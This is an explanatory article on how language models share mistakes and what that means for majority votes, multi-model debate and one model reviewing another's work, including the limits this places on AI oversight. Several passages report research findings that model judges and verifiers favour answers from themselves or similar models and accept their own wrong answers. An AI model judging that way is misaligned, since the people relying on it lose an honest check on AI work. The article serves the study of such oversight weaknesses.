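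About half the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. Another possibility was that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The second explanation would also apply to a coding agent that runs tests before handing over its work, because the remaining errors would be the ones a reviewer is most likely to share.

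The experiment covered one problem, with programs of at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Some of the method's supporters disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot establish independence where failures must be extremely rare. The question is practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that people have begun to generate many programs from one specification.

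### Measuring shared mistakes in language models

The simplest way to compare two models is to count how often they give the same answer, but this is misleading if both are accurate, because they will often agree on the right answer even if they never make the same mistake. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions, so they agree on at least 81%. If each is right only half the time, the minimum is 25%.

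Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, instead looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. This rate, called agreement when both err, matters because a user can see there is a problem when the two answers differ, but may take identical wrong answers as confirmation.

The study covered more than 350 models. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, the average for 349 models was 42%. Most of those questions had ten options, so random choice would have given 13%.

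When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer. After allowing for accuracy, the difference was about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on HELM. Accuracy had a larger effect than developer on HELM, where two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 points more often.

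Agreement when both err does not show how often joint errors occur. Two models could share every wrong answer and still fail together on only one question in a thousand. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that reflects both, which they call CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

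Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 for such a pair and 1 for two models that always agree. It can also use the probabilities that models assign to each option, so two models count as fairly similar if they choose different answers by only a small margin.

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them by chance (0.81 + 0.01/3). If both are wrong on the same 5% of questions and always choose the same wrong answer, they agree on 90%. That increase of 8.7 percentage points gives a CAPA of 0.46, because it is almost half the difference between chance agreement and complete agreement.

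Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA. Models used as judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for the judged models' accuracy.

### Tempting wrong answers

Both studies compare models with a baseline in which all wrong options are equally attractive. But question writers often include one wrong option that looks right. If one of three wrong options draws 75% of the errors and the other two split the rest equally, two models that choose independently will pick the same wrong option on 59% of the questions they both get wrong. A tempting option like this on every question could therefore explain nearly all of the HELM result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

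Tempting wrong answers could also explain why accurate models share more errors, since a good model rules out the implausible options and errs only on the plausible one. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning about proverbs, Gemma 3 27B wrongly chose near matches about 16 percentage points more often than unrelated options, while the errors of a version a hundredth of its size were spread evenly.

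*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a better baseline. In the study, 38 models answered every question in ten question sets five times. For each pair of models, the other 36 were used to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match. Shared errors still exceeded this baseline by about 0.14, on a scale from 0 (no excess) to 1 (the maximum possible). The baseline treats each model's errors as falling on questions at random, so part of the excess may arise because some questions are hard for every model.

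The objection therefore weakens the claim that models think alike, but it doesn't make checks by other models any safer. If the agent and its reviewer both settle on the same wrong answer, the reviewer will miss the error, whatever the reason they agree. Knight and Leveson made the same point about programs that fail on the same input.

The reason two models make the same mistake does matter when choosing a different kind of reviewer. If only language models tend to make that mistake, a person may catch it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, though, and any group of forecasters will err together when something surprising happens. The comparison would be much stronger if people had answered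 the same questions.

### Measurements on models from 2026

Recent models are more accurate, but their remaining errors still overlap heavily. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. The models were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that each err in 8% of cases would both be wrong in about 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

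If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, it is about 1.4. This number describes how much statistical information the judgments contain, but it does not predict how accurate a vote would be.

Each case has only one wrong verdict, so differences in how tempting the wrong options are can't inflate this result. Cases that are hard for all the models could, so Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each case was for a group of small open models. The average correlation among six leading models (these three and three versions of Gemini) hardly changed, going from 0.465 to 0.467. But the cases that are hard for small models may not be the ones that are hard for large models.

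Mistakes in the answer key are a more serious concern. If 5% of the "known" answers were wrong, three judges with independent errors and a true accuracy of about 97% would score 92% and show a correlation of 0.56, which is exactly the pattern observed. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key barely affected the correlation among ten small judges. That is little reassurance, because those judges erred in more than a third of cases, so having a few more correct answers marked wrong made little difference. On a second set of 300 cases, the three leading judges matched the key only 71% of the time, with a correlation of 0.60. Errors in the key could contribute there too, as could standards that the models share with each other but not with the people who wrote the key.

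Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.1%, so the models may share a blind spot like the one in the three-reviewer example. But the best model scored only 83.6%, which is surprisingly low for models of this strength, so some of the joint failures could be grading errors.

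Whether models all failed on the same question also depended on its form. Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions, and at least one model answered each question correctly. When models had to answer 79 of these questions without seeing the options, there were ten that none of them answered correctly. With dozens of models and four options, at least one model will nearly always guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share. An agent's work is usually closer to the open-ended version, since the agent has to come up with a solution without a list of options.

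### What a change of vendor can remove

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so an error or gap in that text can affect all of them. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four families about 300 writing systems and found that the models deviated from the expected answers in nearly the same directions. It attributes this to the web text they share. That is plausible, but developers also build and train the models in similar ways, and the comparison can't separate these causes. Switching to another vendor's model would not fill a gap in the public text.

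Shared methods are another possible cause. Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models rose with accuracy, and that it rose more strongly in models trained to follow instructions. Using Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture, did not seem to make errors much more diverse. Hossain and colleagues briefly trained three small models with reinforcement learning, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect from the far longer training that leading models receive. Using a model from another vendor helps with this cause only if that vendor's methods are different, and most vendors use similar ones.

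Some developers train their models on the output of other models, which can pass on errors directly. This is hard to detect from outside. Kim and colleagues found that when a model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Models from different companies may therefore not have been developed separately.

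Finally, some tasks are hard for everyone or have ambiguous instructions. Changing vendors doesn't help when every model misreads an instruction, or when a scaffold passes false information from the agent to its reviewer. In the second case, though, the user can change what the reviewer sees.

Chen's figures suggest that using a different model matters more than using a different vendor. Repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy. A separate comparison tested 15 models on two sets of questions. On the first set, the correlation was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On the second, it was 0.40 and 0.38. Among the six leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, models from different vendors were about as correlated (0.42) as the three Gemini models were with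 each other (0.40).

A user could also choose models by how differently they behave. Tieman and Markou compressed the answers that pairs of models gave to open-ended prompts to measure how much structure the texts shared. The excess of shared errors was about half as large for the least similar pairs (0.086) as for the most similar ones (0.167). They did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

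But low correlation alone does not make a good checker. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading judge and a small judge had a correlation of 0.07. The study's average figures imply that when a leading judge is wrong, a second leading judge is also wrong about 50% of the time, and a small judge about 43% of the time. The small judge would therefore catch slightly more of the leading judge's errors. But it would also be wrong in about a third of the cases that the leading judge gets right, compared with about 6% for a second leading judge.

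## Majority votes and debates between models

Models that make some of the same errors can still correct one another when their answers differ. The number of errors they remove depends partly on the method for combining their answers, usually a majority vote or a debate.

### How votes and debates work

The simplest vote needs only one model. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so a model can reason differently and reach a different answer each time it is given the same question. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times, reasoning in writing each time, and the most common final answer is kept. This method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points, according to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026).

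A majority vote can also be taken across different models, with one answer from each. A large vote over a single model's answers can only return that model's most common answer, so it can't correct an error the model makes consistently, but another model might.

In a debate, the models also read each other's answers. Yilun Du and four co-authors introduced the method in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, describe the procedure:

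1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, then keeps or revises its own answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a set number of rounds.
4. A majority vote over the final answers decides.

Du and his co-authors tested debate with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported that it produced better arithmetic, factual answers and biographies than a single model did. But three agents that each answer in three rounds produce nine answers, so a fair test compares the debate with a vote over nine independent answers.

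A vote also needs answers that software can match. Two good research reports will never be identical, so some products show users the separate answers instead. Microsoft's Copilot research tool has a Model Council, which gives the same question to GPT and Claude, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary of where they agree and differ and what each contributes. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) reported the launch in March. Perplexity, an AI search company, also has a Model Council, which queries three models and merges their answers, according to Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity*. Both companies suggest that comparing models lets users be more confident in an answer, which is only partly justified because models can agree on a wrong answer.

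### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two options, that each is right with the same probability *p*, that *p* is above one half, and that their errors are independent. A majority of an odd number of voters is then more likely to be right than any one of them, and its probability of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

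Three voters reach the right verdict if all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. Five such voters are right 94.2% of the time.

If *p* is below one half, voting lowers accuracy. When each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. A model with high average accuracy can still be below one half on particular questions. For example, if every question has two options and a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on four-fifths of them but only a 20% chance on the rest, its average accuracy is 80%.

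| Number of votes | Easier questions | Harder questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 10.4% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.8% | 81.1% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The model is right 80% of the time overall, but a majority vote of three raises that by only 1.5 points, rather than the 9.6 points that Condorcet's formula gives. Adding more votes lowers accuracy again, because they help little on the easier questions and turn occasional successes on the harder ones into failures.

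When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if it is more popular than every other answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large enough vote will then almost certainly select it. But their guarantee can require a very large vote. With four options, a 40% chance of the right answer and a 30% chance of the most popular wrong one, it applies only above 400 votes. If a wrong answer is more popular than the right one, a larger vote makes a mistake more likely.

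A majority vote among models of unequal ability can also be less accurate than the best model alone, even if their errors are independent. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, their majority is right only 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker models can outvote the stronger one.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A test of legal knowledge shows how far a real vote can fall short of Condorcet's prediction. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

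| | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| At least one of the 15 models | 98.4% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |

If the models had erred independently at their average rate, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. The vote did beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would help someone who didn't know which model to trust, though someone who already knew to use Gemini would do worse by voting.

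The vote failed on about 48 questions. On five of these, every model was wrong, and some of the five were probably unfair, such as one about a government resolution that the models had not received. On the other 43, at least one model had the right answer but lost the vote.

No way of counting votes can recover all of these, because the same count can occur when the majority is right and when it is wrong. Suppose 11 models choose option C and four choose option B on each of two questions, but the right answer is C on the first and B on the second. A rule based only on the counts would give the same answer to both questions and get one of them wrong. A rule that gave some models more weight could do better. Giving Gemini all the weight would score 90.5%, for example, but finding out which models deserve more weight usually requires questions with known answers. Manrique and colleagues tested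 only an equal vote, so a different rule might recover part of the gap.

Lucky guesses may also inflate the 98.4%, as in Chen's multiple-choice test, because 15 random guesses would include the right option on 98.7% of questions. The models clearly weren't guessing at random, but some of the lone right answers could still be lucky. A user can't tell these from real knowledge without checking the law.

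### Choosing a panel and the limit to its accuracy

A user who can query only a few models per question has to choose which ones. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that the most accurate models make the best panel if their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, a slightly less accurate model can be a better addition than one that repeats the panel's mistakes.

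They tested this with 12 models on 8,366 yes-or-no questions made from a medical exam. Each exam question appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and the models had to say whether the proposed answer was correct. The researchers used 80% of the questions to estimate which verdict was more likely for each possible pattern of yes and no answers, then applied those estimates to the other 20% instead of simply counting votes.

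The selection method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one that provides the most new information about the right answer. In one run it selected GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while selecting by accuracy alone filled the first four places with OpenAI models. Across all runs, its five-model panels had an average error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for panels of the five most accurate models. A method that put more weight on avoiding similar models did worse, with its error rate levelling off at about 17.3%, because it selected weak models such as GPT-4.1-nano, which was right only 67% of the time.

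These gains are small for the number of models added. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 17%, so adding four models removed fewer than one in twenty of its errors. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the error rate was about 15% for the best single model, 14.1% for the chosen panel of six, and 17.1% for all 13 models together. The full panel did badly partly because 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns of answers, and the researchers had only 8,000 questions to learn what each pattern meant.

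Even a perfect rule for combining the answers can't remove all the errors if they are correlated. Turkmen and colleagues represent each model's performance on a question as a score with two parts. One is shared by all the models and reflects how hard the question is, and the other is individual luck. A model errs if its score falls below a threshold. With a very large panel, individual luck averages out and only the shared difficulty matters, so the panel errs whenever a question is hard enough to make most of its members fail. The error rate then approaches

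Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

where ε is the error rate of each model, ρ is the correlation between their scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that each err 20% of the time, the floor is as follows.

| Correlation between scores | Lowest error rate a panel can reach |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 6.2% |
| 0.55 | 12.8% |
| 0.9 | 18.8% |

The average correlation was 0.55 on the medical questions and 0.90 when models judged whether film reviews were positive. These values aren't directly comparable with the correlations between errors in the previous section, which are lower for the same amount of overlap. The formula also assumes that all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated. A real panel can do better if it includes an unusually strong or different model, but adding more models of the same kind won't take it below the floor.

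### Debate compared with a vote of the same cost

Choi and colleagues separated the effects of voting and debating by scoring the same method with and without discussion. Five agents, all copies of one small model, answered questions from seven tests on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The vote used only the agents' first answers, so it needed less computation than any of the debates. The table shows the average scores when every agent read all the others' answers.

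| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate usually beat a single agent, but voting did better than debate on average with both models. On medicine, formal logic and common sense, though, Qwen did somewhat better with two rounds of debate than with a vote. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored almost the same with either method on its two tests.

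Ferreira and colleagues made a stricter comparison using 23 open models, most of them small. They tested a three-round debate among three agents against a vote over nine independent answers from the same model.

| Test | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
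| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference on CommonsenseQA was larger than chance would easily explain. Debate took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as many tokens, because the agents read each other's answers in every round. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* is slightly more favourable to debate, which did a little better than voting on average, though its many wins and losses mostly cancelled out.

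Some reported failures of debate may come from too small a context window. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, the transcripts of five models that reason at length grew until they left no room for an answer, and the scoring program counted the empty replies as wrong. Across all models and tests, debate initially trailed voting by 1.8 points. After the researchers reran the affected debates with a larger window, the difference was less than 0.1 points.

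Larger models may make better use of debate, and most of these tests used small models because those still make enough mistakes to measure. However, *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also found that debate had no advantage over a vote with the same token budget when all agents had the same information. Its experiments included Qwen3.8-27B, which is recent but still far smaller than the leading models.

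### How a debate loses a right answer

Suppose two of five agents have the right answer and the other three share a wrong one. After reading the others' responses, the two may switch to the majority's answer. The unanimous result then looks like stronger evidence than a three-to-two vote, although no new evidence has been added. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents converged on a wrong answer under this kind of social pressure. A right majority can also persuade a wrong minority, but that doesn't change the result of the vote.

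Choi and colleagues use a simple model to explain why discussion might not help on average. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds one for each agent that gives that answer, including itself. For example, five agents might each start with a tally of three for the right answer and two for a wrong one, giving each a 60% chance of answering correctly. On average, three of the five answers will be right, and the tallies become six and four, which is still 60%. If only one answer is right, the chance of a right answer falls to 40%, and if all five are right, it rises to 80%. A single debate can therefore raise or lower an agent's accuracy, but the expected accuracy stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

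Debate can lower the accuracy of the final vote even when it doesn't change the agents' average accuracy, because it makes the agents less independent. If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. If debate makes them unanimous at the same average accuracy, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

In the arithmetic test, the majority vote among Qwen agents was right 99% of the time before discussion but only 67% after three rounds. A single agent scored 81%, so the drop can't easily be explained by agents coming to agree with each other without favoring right or wrong answers. They probably also changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

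In Ferreira and colleagues' study, however, debate corrected more errors than it caused. Of the answers they tracked, 7.6% changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Nearly all the benefit came the first time agents saw each other's answers. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after that exchange and then stayed flat. A vote over independent answers removed about as many errors as debate did.

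The tally model leaves out the possibility that an agent could recognise a better argument and follow it even when most of the others disagreed. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the model with a theory by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat the initial vote under certain conditions. When Choi and colleagues prevented agents from abandoning right answers, Qwen's average score rose to about 83%, but this requires knowing the answers in advance. A practical version, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority, reached about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

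### Where mixed panels and discussion help

Ferreira and colleagues built 80 teams of three different models and tested each on four kinds of task. Debate among the three models averaged 88.4%, and a vote over nine independent answers from the same models averaged 89.4%. The vote did better even though mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities in debate, compared with 43% for teams made up of copies of one model.

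On questions of general knowledge and common sense, mixed teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by at least 10 points in 19 cases. Voting accounted for this improvement, since the corresponding votes gained an average of 16.4 points in those cases, compared with 13.5 for the debates. One likely reason for the improvement is that each model knows some facts the others don't. The Colombian law questions also tested knowledge, but that panel included one model clearly stronger than most of the others. Mixing models therefore seems most useful when they have similar ability and none is already very good.

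There are a few cases where debate beat the vote:

- In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, teams of four models with a second copy of the weakest gained 2.8 points over a vote on MMLU. This was the only significant win for debate among the 20 combinations of team type and task, so it may be due to chance.
- When Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, debate scored up to 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for a vote. With a similar set of roles, the same kind of debate scored at most 80.3% on GSM8K, compared with 93.7% for a vote.
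- *HCP-MAD* (2026), a debate method for different models, scored 54.0% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 52.5% for a simple majority vote. The scores match whole numbers out of 198, the size of the commonly used version of GPQA, which would make the difference three questions.

These gains are small and mostly on questions that depend on specialised knowledge. Giving copies of one model different roles is not a reliable substitute for using different models. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, debates between copies with assigned personalities averaged 81.9%, compared with 84.4% for ordinary debates.

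The case for discussion is strongest when no agent has all the necessary information. One agent might have read a program's error log and another its settings, and the fault may be obvious only to someone who has seen both. A vote can't combine these facts, because it only chooses among answers that are each based on part of the information. He and colleagues prove that no method of choosing among independent answers can have an accuracy higher than the rate at which at least one of those answers is right. When they split the facts between agents and had each agent pass on what only it knew, groups using a model with 27 billion parameters exceeded this limit by about a third.

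What the agents tell each other affects the result. He et al. cite research showing that groups of people and groups of models tend to discuss what everyone already knows and overlook facts known to only one member. The successful groups in He et al. forwarded facts and did not argue about the answer. This is closer to how sub-agents work when each reads a different part of a long text and reports what it found.

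## Review of one model's work by another

A reviewer model looks for errors in a finished piece of work, whereas a vote or a debate picks one answer from several. Review suits the output of agents because software can rarely count that output as votes. But a reviewer can do harm by reporting an error that isn't there, and a correct finding removes an error only if the agent or a person accepts it and makes the right change.

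### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall is the share of real errors that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of its findings that are real errors, and the other findings are false alarms. Researchers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table compares two invented reviewers of a program with 20 faults.

| | Findings | Real faults found | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
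|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reviewer | 10 | 8 | 2 | 40% | 80% | 53% |
| Thorough reviewer | 40 | 14 | 26 | 70% | 35% | 47% |

The cautious reviewer has the higher F1, but the thorough one may still be more useful. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI weighs this for its code reviewer. The value of a finding is what it saves if it is right, times the chance that it is right, minus the effort of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. Suppose checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If each fault found saves an hour, the cautious reviewer saves six hours in total and the thorough one three. If each fault found saves five hours, the cautious reviewer saves 38 hours and the thorough one 59.

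OpenAI chose to give up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models as code reviewers, accounts for differences in severity by including a version of F1 in which a critical finding counts eight times as much as a minor one.

A reviewing model can make fewer mistakes when it has better information. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 read the whole codebase and run code, instead of showing it only the proposed change, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

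Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose an agent gets 990 of 1,000 steps right, and a reviewer catches seven of the ten errors but also rejects 5% of the correct steps, or about 50. Only 12% of the steps it rejects are wrong. The reviewer's precision falls as the agent improves, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

Precision can be high simply because nearly every item is a positive. In *SWE-Bench++* (2025), three models and two people screened candidate tasks for a coding benchmark, and all five had a precision between 93% and 96%. The published rates imply that about 89% of the items were positives, so flagging everything would have given a precision of about 89%. The reviewers differed much more in recall and in the share of negatives they wrongly flagged. GPT-5 had a recall of 37% and wrongly flagged 15% of the negatives, while Claude Sonnet 4 had a recall of 92% and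 wrongly flagged 62%.

False alarms are a particular problem when models judge whether code does what a user asked for. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently reject correct programs, and that more elaborate instructions can make them do so more often. The paper calls these mistakes false negatives because it treats acceptance as the positive result. An agent that trusts such a reviewer may break code that already worked.

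### How researchers know which errors were there

Measuring recall, the share of real errors a reviewer finds, requires a list of those errors, and every way of getting one has drawbacks. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code and then rate critiques of it. Planting errors gives researchers a known list, but these errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make themselves.

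*SWE-PRBench* (2026) instead uses comments that human engineers wrote while reviewing 350 real code changes. These are more realistic, but people miss errors too. If a model finds a fault the engineers overlooked, no comment matches the finding, so it looks like a false alarm.

Trębacz and colleagues tested a new reviewer's recall on problems that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The test excludes problems that both reviewers miss, so it probably overstates recall.

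### Why a model is a poor judge of its own work

The simplest review is to ask a model to check what it has just written. The model then lacks the same knowledge as before, and its input contains the whole conversation in which it made the error. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites several earlier studies that found problems with this:

- Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.
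- Kamoi and colleagues (2024) concluded that the difficulty lies in detecting the error. Tyen and colleagues (2024) likewise found that models could correct reasoning errors if somebody told them where the errors were, but could not find them.
- Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models used as evaluators favour their own text, which is called self-preference.

Self-correction lowers accuracy when a model changes more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then reviews all its answers. If it corrects five of the 20 wrong answers but replaces eight of the 80 right ones with wrong ones, its score falls to 77.

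These studies tested models that are now old. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) made a later and much larger comparison, covering 37 open models and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge. One model solved each problem, and a verifier, which could be the same model, judged whether the answer was correct.

Lu and colleagues measured how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. With unlimited attempts, the final accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are right, so

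verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy.

For example, suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers. If the verifier also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, 77% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 3 points. A verifier that accepts everything produces no gain, although its verdicts on this solver's answers would still be right 60% of the time.

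Models gained most when a model from another family checked their answers, and least when they checked their own. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers written by themselves or by closely related models. In this experiment, the verifier saw only the problem and the answer, so a long conversation can't explain the weak results of self-checking.

Self-preference is one possible reason that models benefit less from checking their own work. Among 12 of the models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Another possible reason is that recent reasoning models already check their work while solving the problem, so a second check by the same model adds less. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3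 and Qwen2.5 models.

Part of outside verifiers' advantage in this comparison may also come from differences in ability rather than from independence. A strong model checking other families mostly checks weaker models, which make more errors and probably more obvious ones. A verifier can add at most 10 percentage points to the accuracy of a solver that is already right 90% of the time.

Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A completed Sudoku, for example, takes seconds to check. But to check a fact, a model needs roughly the knowledge it would have needed to state the fact correctly.

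The largest models in the study had 72 billion parameters, and none was from 2026. Evidence from OpenAI's code reviewer is somewhat more favourable to self-review. The reviewer and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are the same underlying model with different tasks. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people.

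A model can therefore make useful comments on its own work when it reviews that work as a separate task. But these are the company's own figures, and they are closer to a measure of precision than of recall. An author can only act on comments the reviewer makes, so the figures don't count the errors it missed. In the test on known problems, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the problems in Codex's code than in human code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to think.

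### Three changes at once

Moving a review from the agent to another model usually changes three things:

- **The context.** The reviewer starts without the conversation that produced the work, which removes the agent's earlier arguments and any context rot.
- **The model.** A different model may know things that the first one doesn't, although the errors of leading models overlap heavily.
- **The ability of the reviewer.** A stronger model may find more errors simply because it is stronger.

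A user can get the first benefit without a second model, by opening a new session with the same one. If the third explains most of the improvement, it may be better to give the whole job to the stronger model. The best setup therefore depends on which of the three is responsible, but tests of products rarely separate them.

GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes, for example, a reviewer built into the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI and named after the toy to which programmers traditionally explain their code. The reviewer uses a different model from the main agent, which GitHub says makes the two less likely to share blind spots. It can read the code but not edit it. It ignores style and sorts its findings into problems that must be fixed, problems that should be fixed, and suggestions. The main agent then decides what to do with the findings.

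GitHub tested review by a second model on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs to real software. Having GPT-5.4 review Claude Sonnet 4.6's work closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On problems that involve at least three files and normally take more than 70 steps, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the reviewer than without it. In one case, the reviewer found a loop that overwrote the same entry on every pass, which would have silently removed three of four categories from every search.

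This is among the better evidence for cross-model review because it measures finished repairs rather than the number of findings. But GitHub's announcement doesn't give the underlying scores, so a gain of 74.7% of the gap could still be small. It also doesn't compare GPT-5.4 with a second Claude session as reviewer, or report how well GPT-5.4 does the repairs alone. Sonnet may have improved because the reviewer was a different model, because it was a better model, or because any second review would have helped.

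In May, GitHub (2026) extended the feature so that Claude now reviews work by GPT models and GPT-5.5 can review work by Claude. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a Codex plugin that runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a similar tool released by OpenAI, which lets users of Anthropic's agent have OpenAI's agent inspect the work without leaving the program. It offers an ordinary code review and an "adversarial" one that challenges design decisions.

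### An experiment with 150 planted errors

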